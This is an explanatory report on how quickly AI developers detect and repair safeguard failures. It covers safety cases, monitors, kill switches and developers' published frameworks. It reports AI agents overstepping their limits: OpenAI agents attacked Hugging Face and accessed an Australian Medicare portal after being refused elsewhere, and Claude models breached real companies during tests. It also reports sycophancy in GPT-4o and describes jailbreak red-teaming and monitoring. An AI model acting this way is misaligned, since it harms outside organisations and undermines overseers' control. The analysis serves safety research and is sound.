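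OpenAI now runs monitors that read the models' written reasoning during training and testing. It believes they would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the attack. Earlier versions left a gap in coverage because they focused on models that staff used for coding. The claim is plausible, since the agents often stated their intentions openly. But OpenAI made it after studying this incident in detail, and monitors that can detect this incident may not detect a different one. A day's warning also helps only if staff act on it within a day, and after the June alert OpenAI took eight days to take the compromised service offline.

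### The Australian Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records for similar behaviour and found that on 18 June an unreleased model had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model's task was to research spending on medicines, and that it ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

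TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI took another 30 days to tell the Australian government, which announced the incident on 24 September. Using the announcement date to measure detection time would give 98 days instead of 54. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had failed to detect the access, and that an investigation would examine why.

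Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI emailed an address that the agency running the portal keeps for security tips from the public. Staff read the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. It had stayed open for a month after OpenAI learned of it, and another attacker could have used it.

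OpenAI also did not fully understand the incident after noticing it. The email stated that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. But OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved, according to IT-Online.

A monitor could have caught this behaviour while it was happening. Before turning to the Medicare portal, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, and continuing to look for a way in after being refused access is a fairly distinctive pattern. OpenAI had the necessary records but had not previously searched them for this behaviour. It found the incident in them about three weeks after tracing the Hugging Face attack.

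### Anthropic's and Google's tests

Anthropic also reviewed its tests after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July. Nine days later, it announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The tests were supposed to run in isolated, fictional environments, but Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that a misconfiguration had made real systems accessible.

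The earliest incidents date from April, according to the news site The State of AI, so they went unnoticed for between 82 and 120 days. Two of the three organisations had not noticed them either.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six that were affected. A random audit would have been a poor way to find them, because reviewers would have had to read about 55,000 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

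Checking the test environment would have been much easier. Before each test, a program could try to connect to an outside address and cancel the test if the connection succeeds. This check doesn't depend on predicting what the model will do, and it would detect the misconfiguration before any model exploited it.

Regular reviews would also have helped. If Anthropic had reviewed its runs every 30 days and each review had taken nine days, an incident would have gone unnoticed for 24 days on average and 39 at most. That is slow, but much faster than waiting for a competitor to disclose a similar problem.

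bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026), a Ukrainian news report about the Medicare incident, mentions that a Google Gemini model gained access to three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May. The report doesn't say when Google noticed, so we can't tell from it how long detection took.

### Two failures in public products

Two cases from 2025 show how quickly developers noticed when a product used by the public got worse. Neither involved a safeguard against misuse.

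On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI described the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By 27 April, it had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong, and the next day it began to withdraw the update. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and it released the update anyway because its other tests and a small user trial looked good.

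Anthropic took longer to notice three infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the first bug began on 5 August and sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, rising to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Users complained, but Anthropic began investigating only in late August, after complaints became more frequent. Two other bugs had started in late August, and the three bugs' overlapping symptoms made each one harder to identify.

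Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had problems. In early August, a test on the live service would have needed about 373 requests for a 95% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, and the grader would then have had to recognise the slightly worse answer.

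### The delays side by side

Each delay in the table runs from the start of the incident until the developer recognised it. For the three Anthropic bugs, the delay runs from the start of the earliest bug.

| Incident | Began | Noticed first by | Developer noticed | Delay | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update | 25 April 2025 | Users | 27 April 2025 | 2 days | 29 April 2025 |
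| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face | 20 July 2026 | 9 days | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's infrastructure bugs | 5 August 2025 | Users | Late August 2025 | Over 3 weeks | Full account on 17 September 2025 |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI | 11 August 2026 | 54 days | 24 September 2026 |
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | April 2026 | Anthropic, in at least two of three cases | 21 to 30 July 2026 | 82 to 120 days | 30 July 2026 |
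| Google's Gemini test | May 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Unknown | By September 2026 |

Outsiders prompted most of these discoveries. Users complained about the two products. Hugging Face detected the July attack before OpenAI knew of it, which led OpenAI to search its records and find the Medicare incident. OpenAI's disclosure then led Anthropic to search its own records. Three of the five known delays therefore belong to one chain of discoveries. Without it, the Medicare and Anthropic incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer.

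Failures seem to be noticed sooner when more people can see them and have a reason to report them. Every ChatGPT user could see the flattery, and OpenAI responded within days. The first Anthropic bug initially affected fewer than one request in 100 to one model, and the company took weeks to respond. Nobody outside the company was watching the test runs, and some of those incidents went unnoticed for months.

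A failure of the biology classifier would probably resemble the test runs more than the sycophantic GPT-4o update. People who get dangerous answers won't complain, so the two-day delay with GPT-4o is a poor guide to how quickly the developer would notice.

If the classifier failed completely and the developer took nine days to notice, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face, about 3,000 harmful requests would get through, compared with the 100 a month allowed under the risk model. Over 54 days, about 18,000 would get through.

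### What the incident record leaves out

Five delays are too few for a reliable average. The median is a little over three weeks, but even if the cases were a random sample of all failures, a 94% confidence interval for the true median would run from two days to as many as 120. The longest delays are even more uncertain. If one failure in ten took more than a year to notice, there would be a 59% chance that five random cases included none of them.

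The cases are not a random sample, however. An incident enters the record only if somebody discovers it and makes it public, and failures that take longer to notice are less likely to have been discovered yet. Suppose that failures begin at a steady rate throughout a year, and that developers notice half of them after 10 days and half after 300. Someone who collects the known cases at the end of the year will find almost all the quick ones, but only those slow ones that began in the first 65 days. Their average delay will be about 55 days, while the true average is 155. Failures that nobody ever notices would raise the true figure further.

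The table is also biased towards incidents that companies find hard to keep quiet, such as attacks found by an outside organisation or failures in products used by millions of people. A company can more easily keep quiet about a classifier that stopped working for a week without known harm. The table includes no case of a misuse classifier on a public product falling below its threshold, though it would be surprising if that had never happened. The closest known case is the eleven-month gap on Anthropic's feedback platforms, which lasted longer than any delay in the table.

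Companies that search their records carefully will report more incidents than companies that don't. OpenAI and Anthropic appear often here partly because they ran large reviews and published the results. Comparing developers by their number of reported incidents would therefore be unfair, and might discourage them from looking for more.

The test incidents also differ from failures of public products in ways that make it hard to infer how long a public product's failure would go unnoticed. OpenAI had deliberately removed some safeguards from the models that attacked Hugging Face. When it later ran the same test on a model with the instructions and software that surround its public products, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about how often a public product would behave this way, but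 better evidence about how well the companies notice unexpected behaviour, because the same companies run both the tests and the products.

### What developers changed afterwards

After the 2025 failures, Anthropic planned more sensitive evaluations that would run continuously on the systems serving customers. OpenAI committed to blocking a release when testers have serious doubts about a model's behaviour, even if the measurements look good.

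OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face attack go further, because they also cover what staff must do after an alert. OpenAI aims to extend its monitoring of the models' reasoning to all work where they can use tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of an alert. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under that rule, the on-call staff on 27 June would have been expected to pause the test unless they could establish that the alert was false. OpenAI is also working on software that would stop a test automatically if nobody responds.

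If OpenAI met these targets when a safeguard like the biology classifier failed completely, about 14 harmful requests would get through between the flag and the pause. But the 30 minutes start only when a monitor flags the activity, and the targets don't limit the time before the flag, which accounts for most of the delay in the Medicare and Anthropic cases. A rule that pauses work whenever staff are unsure will also disrupt a lot of work if false alarms are common.

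OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports that Anthropic temporarily halted some training and strengthened its security. After an attack on its systems that took place largely over a weekend, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company would also now notify affected organisations immediately. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Early notices will sometimes be wrong, as the changed account of the stolen credentials shows. But with immediate notice, the portal's operators could have closed the weakness a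 month sooner. OpenAI is also reviewing tests back to November 2025, which may add older incidents and longer delays to the record.

These are mostly promises and targets, and OpenAI's report gives no measured detection times for the new monitors. The company could measure them with unannounced drills in which staff have to find and stop a harmless program that behaves like an escaping agent. OpenAI says it is adding automated probes to check that its controls work. If it published how long each probe went unnoticed, outsiders would have a record of detection delays without waiting for real failures.

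## Safety cases that join the evidence to a deadline for repair

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set targets for how quickly its staff must respond to an alert. Whether those targets are fast enough depends on how quickly risk grows after a safeguard fails. A developer can compare the two in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that the debate about using them for frontier AI is still new. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

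*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such an argument for an invented developer whose assistant, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that the assistant with safeguards adds no more than an amount *T* of expected harm. *T* is a limit on risk, like the risk tolerance in the scheme of Campos and colleagues, rather than the efficacy threshold of any one classifier.

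### From red teamers' hours to an estimate of risk

Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps of a dangerous project. Red team members try to get answers to as many as they can, in any order. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. This produces a curve for each red team member, showing how many requests they have fulfilled after a given time spent getting around the safeguards.

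Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer measures them separately. It tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. A second team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get past the developer's identity checks. The developer then combines all the curves into one estimate, *E*(*r*), of the time it takes to get *r* requests past the safeguards.

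That time reduces risk only if attackers aren't willing to spend it. Clymer and colleagues therefore add an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. It covers novices who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on an attempt, so it doesn't apply to well-funded groups. The expected harm per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to work, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after working for a time *t*. Experts estimate *p*₀(*t*) for a world without the assistant and *p*₁(*t*) for the assistant without safeguards. If an attacker would make *Q* requests a day, the curve for the protected assistant, *p*₂, follows from

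*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*)

An attacker needs the same *r* answers for the same chance of success but has to spend an extra *E*(*r*) getting them. The added risk is the expected harm with the protected assistant minus the expected harm with no assistant.

Suppose 20 novices a year attempt an attack, and each has a 1% chance of success once they have 60 answers from the assistant. Without safeguards they get two answers a day, so they need 30 days. The safeguards add a day per answer, which raises the total to 90 days. Without the assistant, the same work takes 180 days. Suppose also that 40% of people will work for at least 30 days, and that this share halves with every further 30 days.

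| Situation | Days of work needed | People who work that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 180 | 1.25% | 0.0025 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 40% | 0.08 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 90 | 10% | 0.02 |

The safeguards reduce the assistant's added risk from 0.0775 to 0.0175 successful attacks a year, or by about 77%. They do this by making most people give up before they get an answer, though every answer is still possible to get.

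### Acting a month ahead

The evasion time can fall after release because many more people are looking for jailbreaks. The hypothetical developer therefore follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below *T*. It keeps the red team working during deployment, sometimes for months at a time, and lets testers buy jailbreaks on black markets as an attacker could. If it predicts that risk will exceed *T*, it improves the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

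Prediction is central because a repair may take up to a month. The developer has to act when the risk it forecasts for a month from now reaches *T*. If it waited until today's risk reached *T*, risk would stay too high throughout the repair.

This works only if risk rises slowly, even when a safeguard fails suddenly. Clymer and colleagues expect a slow rise because an attack takes a novice weeks or months. They simulate a deployment in which a universal jailbreak makes all the safeguards useless. People partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster, unprotected speed. With the example inputs, risk passes *T* three months after the jailbreak appears, so repairs made within a month would be in time.

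Other inputs can give a much shorter deadline than three months. In the example with 20 novices, if *T* is 0.04 added attacks a year and a universal jailbreak appears, the added risk reaches *T* within 16 days. By then, someone who has worked for 58 days has spent 42 of them at a third of full speed and 16 at full speed. That equals 30 days at full speed, which is enough to finish, and about 21% of people work for 58 days. For the deadline to be three months, every duration in the example would have to be about five and a half times as long. A developer therefore has to justify its own deadline and can't simply use the three-month figure.

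The month allowed for repairs is also an assumption. Clymer and colleagues call it "an arbitrary stand-in" for however long a developer conservatively expects to need.

Four of the claims in their safety case concern time:

| Claim | Evidence in the example | Evidence a real developer would need |
|---|---|---|
| C2.1: The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within a month | Its written policies | Timed repairs and unannounced drills |
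| C2.2.4: The model gives an upper bound on the risk that would emerge over the next month or more if the safeguards suddenly stopped working | Experts' view that the simulation's assumptions are cautious | Data on how long attackers' projects take and how often people resume them |
| C2.3: The risk forecast a month ahead is below *T*, so a repair within a month keeps it there | The definition of the threshold | A recent forecast, and proof of the other claims it depends on |
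| C3: The safeguards stay in place | Its policies, and the view that no outsider is likely to remove them | Continuous checks that they are running on every product |

Clymer and colleagues word C2.1 in two ways. In their summary, the month begins when the developer identifies risk rising *towards* the threshold, but in the full argument it begins when the developer identifies risk *above* the threshold. Under the second wording, a developer could keep its promise while risk stayed above the threshold for a month, so only the first fits the rest of the argument.

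The weakest assumption behind C2.2.4 is that a jailbreak doesn't change the number or timing of attempts. News of a jailbreak could bring back people who gave up halfway, and they might need only a few more days to finish.

C2.3 depends on how old the evidence is. If the red team last tested the safeguards two months ago, a forecast for next month has to cover three months. Clymer and colleagues recommend continuous testing for this reason, and suggest that a bug bounty could provide it.

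### A timing budget

The month in C2.1 begins when the developer identifies the problem, so it leaves out the time before anyone notices. A footnote in the paper instead describes the month as time to notice *and* mitigate the risk. A developer can avoid the ambiguity by writing out the whole budget:

detection delay + decision time + repair time < time for risk to reach the threshold

If risk takes three months to reach the threshold, and the decision and repair take one month, the developer has up to two months to notice the problem. The hypothetical biology classifier would seem to meet this deadline, since its alarm takes about 30 days to detect a jump in the miss rate from 0.5% to 2%.

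But that classifier has a stricter limit, because at a 2% miss rate it reaches its monthly allowance of 100 misses after 15 days. By the time the alarm goes off, about 200 harmful requests have got through. If the decision and repair take another month, the total reaches about 400.

The alarm needs about 900 labelled harmful attempts to detect this jump. If labelling, deciding and repairing take *L* days in total, the developer has 15 − *L* days to collect them and needs about 900/(15 − *L*) a day:

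| Time for labelling, decision and repair | Labelled attempts needed per day |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 64 |
| 5 days | 90 |
| 10 days | 180 |
| 14 days | 900 |
| 15 days or more | No number is enough |

The developer now labels 30 cases a day. It would have to triple that and finish everything else within five days. These delays are averages, and the alarm will sometimes take much longer, so a careful developer would collect more cases. The more sensitive alarm setting would halve the number of cases needed but raise the risk of false alarms.

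The developer can also stop the harm before it repairs the safeguard. For instance, it could give detailed biology answers only to verified researchers until it has fixed the classifier. The time needed to impose the restriction then replaces repair time in the time budget. Legitimate biologists without verified accounts would lose access to those answers, needlessly if the alarm is false.

A total failure uses up the month's allowance in about seven hours. Even if the developer planted enough requests to set off the alarm within 45 minutes, it would have little more than six hours to restrict access, so someone with the authority to do that would have to be on call at night.

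### How quickly developers can repair a safeguard

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a developer can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing one successful example. They used six kinds of jailbreak against three language models, each with a classifier that read incoming requests. For each kind, a language model wrote 1,000 variations on the example, and the team retrained the classifier on them.

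The success rate of new attacks of the same kinds fell by a factor of more than 240, and the success rate of modified versions that the classifier had not seen fell by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly. The variations accounted for much of the improvement. Retraining on the original examples alone left an average success rate of 12% over both sets of attacks, compared with about 1.3% when the team used all the variations.

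If one new jailbreak raised the biology classifier's miss rate from 0.5% to 2%, a repair that blocked about 94% of the jailbreak's variants would lower the rate to about 0.6%. That would be enough, at least until attackers found another jailbreak.

The experiment measures how many examples a repair needs, though, not how many hours it takes. It also assumes that the developer can recognise a successful attack afterwards, which is the hardest part of monitoring live traffic. The researchers prepared the modified attacks themselves, so nobody adapted an attack to the repaired classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the method might find ways to evade it, and that rapid response may be inadequate if a single answer can cause substantial harm.

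The hypothetical developer in the safety case retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. To test these repairs when jailbreaks are rare, Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer make several variations of each jailbreak found and give them to different testers, who continue from there. This would show whether the daily update blocks a type of attack or only one wording, and would give the developer evidence for C2.1 before a real emergency.

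Real repair times are harder to find, and the clearest ones concern the isolation of models in training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company used the time to strengthen its research systems and test them with attacks, and some work stayed paused for longer.

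In September, another model got past its isolation and reached the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This was much faster than detection in the incidents earlier that summer. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. The pause lasted until OpenAI was willing to resume training, so fixing the specific flaw may have taken much less time.

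Those 11 days had little effect on OpenAI's timing budget, because the affected models were not training in the meantime. The important factor was how quickly the company could stop them. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that OpenAI announced in November for its research computers. Each job needs permission from Control Room when it asks a model for output, and output ends within 35 seconds of a stop order from a person or a monitor. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests, so a fault can't silently leave models running without it.

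The 35 seconds don't include the time spent on detection or on deciding to stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that OpenAI has not published independent tests of the system or said how often false alerts have stopped jobs. Control Room also covers only research. OpenAI says it already has ways to take its public models offline, but doing so would interrupt service for very many customers, so staff would probably hesitate longer.

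Developers can also lose time by misjudging a problem's severity. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent after its release. CAISI at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them, but further work produced an attack that succeeded about half the time and could have given an attacker control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI says the collaboration created "rapid feedback loops" for repairs, but a developer that relied on the first assessment might have delayed them.

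### Tying each claim to a live measurement

A safety case can go out of date even if its text stays the same, a problem that makers of self-driving cars also face. Under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, they attach safety performance indicators to the claims in their safety cases. Each indicator is a measurement with a limit, and a reading beyond the limit shows that the claim is false. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its cars pass too close to a cyclist at most once in every 100,000 passes. If the cars' records show a higher rate, the claim is false, even if no car has hit anyone.

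Safety performance indicators go further than KCIs, because they can also test what a safety case assumes about staff, attackers and the red team. For the biology classifier, a developer that allows itself five days for decisions and repairs might choose these:

| Claim | Live measurement | Reading that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can repair the classifier within five days | Time from alarm to verified repair, in drills and real cases | Any repair that takes longer |
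| The red team learns of public jailbreaks quickly | Days between a jailbreak's first appearance online and the red team's report | More than three days |
| The risk forecast is below the threshold | The uplift model's forecast, recalculated each week | A forecast at or above the threshold |
| The classifier runs on every product | Planted requests from ordinary accounts | Any product where the classifier does not check them |

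Engineers call a safety case dynamic when measurements like these keep it up to date. The links between claims matter as much as the measurements. If a repair drill takes eight days instead of five, the claim about repairs is false, and conclusions that relied on it no longer hold. A five-day forecast is then too short, so the developer has to speed up its repairs or forecast eight days ahead.

A missing measurement also needs a response. In October 2026, three American government bodies published voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' control. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, shutdown policies should cover monitor outages as well as unintended behaviour, and operators should check that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting the agents. In a dynamic safety case, a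 claim would likewise lose its support as soon as its indicator stopped producing data.

Some claims have no good indicator. For example, the evasion curves are useful only if the experts' harmful requests resemble what attackers need, and a developer sees few real attacks to compare them with. The developer still has to schedule human reviews of such claims.

### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

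Several of the guidelines would shorten parts of the timing budget. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines call for a live monitor that misses few misaligned actions, and an alert system that contacts on-call staff and can pause a run automatically. Developers would also keep records that nobody can alter, which would make incidents easier to investigate. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run.

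An automatic pause limits the decision time even if nobody responds to an alert. But it would not have helped before the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's staff responded to the June alert and let the test continue.

The September guidelines cover training, not deployment. OpenAI has since extended the idea by requiring researchers to link every job that runs AI agents to an approved safety case. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. A safety case for a public product would need evidence about outside attackers, which a training case largely does not need.

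In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi calls the September guidelines far better than current practice but doubts that following them all would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his objections is that the guidelines are a list, and a list covers only the dangers its writers thought of. He would also count a model's attempt to break the rules as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This would give developers more data, because blocked attempts are probably much more common than successful ones.

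### Objections and replies

The uplift model depends on numbers that nobody has measured, so experts have to estimate how many people will attempt an attack, how long they will persist, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they would do. In the example with 20 novices, if experts guess that 20% rather than 10% of people will work for 90 days, the added risk more than doubles, from 0.0175 to 0.0375 attacks a year.

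Clymer and colleagues accept that theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They suggest erring on the side of caution, but warn that too much caution could amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. Caution compounds across the estimates, so a developer that doubles each of the four to be safe will overstate the risk roughly 16-fold, and may conclude that it can't release an AI model whose risk is well within its tolerance.

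The model is more trustworthy for comparing risks than for estimating their absolute levels. The number of attempts and the damage per success scale the risk by the same factor with or without safeguards, so an error in either doesn't change the estimate that safeguards remove 77% of the added risk. A developer can therefore use the model to learn that a new jailbreak has quadrupled the risk, even without knowing the level well. But *T* is an absolute limit, so comparisons alone can't show that the risk is below it.

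Confirmation bias is a danger in any safety case, because the people who write one usually want to reach a particular conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. A developer whose safeguards have had no known failures could easily make the same assumption.

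Clymer and colleagues address this problem for the red team. They propose that its members should own no shares in the company and earn large sums for breaking the safeguards, and that the people who build the safeguards should not see the test requests. These rules don't restrain the managers who choose the experts, set the inputs to the uplift model and want to release the product. OpenAI's guidelines include written dissents, in which staff imagine how the plan might fail. Outsiders can also check the claims. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with four independent assessors, whose work will complement its safety cases.

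Some harms can happen before developers have had a month, or even a day, to make repairs. Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to justify if an attacker can cause significant harm with a few requests, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open question.

Claim C3 is the most vulnerable part of the argument. In the paper's summary, C3 is the claim that safeguards will stay in place and "maintain effectiveness" throughout the deployment, which is much of what the developer set out to prove. In the full argument, C3 is narrower and claims only that the safeguards will stay in place or improve. The developer then has to show through continuous red teaming that the safeguards still work, and needs C3 only to rule out their removal.

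Even the narrower claim has little support. The example cites the developer's own policies and the judgement that no outsider is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. But one of Anthropic's own settings caused the eleven-month gap on its feedback platforms, and a red team attacking the main product would not have found the gap.

A developer therefore has to support C3 with measurements of coverage on every product, and include the time between those measurements in its budget.

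## Published commitments, outside reviews and legal duties

A developer can measure whether its safeguards are running on every product, but outsiders rarely see the measurements. They mostly see the developer's promises, set out in a frontier safety framework. This is a published policy on how the developer will test, monitor and control its most capable models. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least twelve companies that had published or announced one.

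### What SaferAI's review found

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria and published their reasons for each score. They assessed only the frameworks, not system cards or research papers, because a framework is a lasting commitment while a system card may describe a single test.

Total scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing promise on each criterion would score 54%. These totals come from a version of the review completed in March 2026 or later, and some differ in other versions.

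Four criteria bear most directly on whether a safeguard stays effective after release:

| Company | Would notice a breach | Numerical thresholds for deployed safeguards | Outsiders review the monitoring methods | Outsiders repeat the safeguard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Meta | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
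| G42 | 25% | 0% | 25% | 10% |
| Cohere | 25% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| NVIDIA and Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon, Magic and xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first column shows scores for criterion 3.2.2.1, which covers how well companies justify that their safeguards won't fall below a threshold unnoticed. A mark of 50% means that a company addresses the criterion moderately well but leaves important gaps. The scale has no marks between 25% and 50% or between 50% and 75%, so companies with quite different promises can get the same score. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both received 50%, although Anthropic's framework required it to specify in advance what evidence would show that risk was acceptable, while Google DeepMind wrote only that it may update its safeguards if monitoring shows a need.

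The total scores barely measure whether safeguards stay effective. Multiplying the weights shows that criterion 3.2.2.1 counts for 2% of the total and numerical thresholds for deployed safeguards count for less than 1%, so a company could score zero on both and still get 97% overall.

Companies also can't fix these two gaps by copying each other. The highest score any company has received on numerical thresholds for deployed safeguards is 10%. On risk governance, by contrast, a company could score 75% by adopting the best existing promises. Stelling and colleagues suggest that scores on risk analysis may be low partly because the necessary methods don't exist yet.

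### Why a missing number matters

If the developer of the biology classifier promised only that its safeguards would remain "robust", an outside statistician with all its data could not determine whether it had kept that promise. If the developer had instead published a limit on the miss rate, the statistician could use the ten misses in 2,000 tests before release to calculate an upper bound of about 0.85%, which meets a limit of 1% but does not support a limit of 0.5%.

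A developer that claims it would notice a breach also needs to state how large a rise in the miss rate it must detect and how quickly. Otherwise, it can call almost any alarm adequate. With 30 labelled attempts a day, an alarm takes about 30 days to detect a jump in the miss rate to 2%, but 143 days to detect a jump to 1.1%, even if the developer designs it to detect the smaller jump.

Stelling and colleagues give a jailbreak success rate below 1% and a refusal rate above 99% as examples of measurable thresholds. To make such a figure checkable, a developer would also have to state what counts as one attempt, how it finds the attempts and how confident it needs to be. For the biology classifier, a checkable promise might have three parts:

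- On every product, the classifier misses at most 1% of harmful requests, with each request counted separately.
- The developer labels at least 90 harmful attempts a day, chosen by a stated method, and sets its alarm to detect a jump to 2%.
- Labelling, the decision on what to do and the repair take at most five days in total.

An outsider with access to the records could check each part. The developer might fail, but everyone would know what failure meant.

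Developers set some numerical targets outside their frameworks. OpenAI's target of 95% recall for its biology topic classifier appeared in a system card for one product, so SaferAI didn't count it in its review. Excluding it was reasonable, because a target for one product doesn't commit the company to anything for later products.

A company that is unsure where to set a threshold can still publish a provisional number and explain later why it changed it. Without any number, outsiders can't tell a change of threshold from a decline in the safeguard. One argument against publishing thresholds is that nobody yet knows the right ones. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic admitted that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for dangerous capabilities.

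### xAI's limit of one in 20

xAI looks like an exception. Its framework of 20 August 2025 makes release conditional on the system answering fewer than one in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries. The Future of Life Institute's document on risk analysis, from November 2025, describes this as a quantitative threshold, yet SaferAI gives xAI 0% for numerical safeguard thresholds.

Both reviewers took the figure from the August version of the framework, so a change of framework doesn't explain the difference. They classify the figure differently. The institute lists it under risk tolerance and adds that xAI doesn't relate it to any specific safeguard. Stelling and colleagues treat it as the threshold of a key risk indicator, a measure of how dangerous the model is, with "no deployment" as the required response. They give xAI 10% for numerical risk thresholds and nothing for safeguard thresholds.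 So neither reviewer counts the figure as a minimum standard for a safeguard.

SaferAI's classification is debatable, and there is a fair case for giving xAI partial credit. If xAI runs the test with its filters on, an answer rate below 5% is a miss rate below 5%, similar to the refusal rate that SaferAI gives as an example of a safeguard threshold. Stelling and colleagues themselves remark that xAI seems to use its benchmarks to measure risk both before and after safeguards.

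Even then, the figure would be little evidence that the safeguards stay effective. xAI makes it a condition for releasing a system but doesn't promise to keep measuring it on live traffic. The limit is also lenient. With 10,000 harmful requests a month, a 5% miss rate would let 500 through. If each request had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who sent 14 would have about a 51% chance of getting at least one answer.

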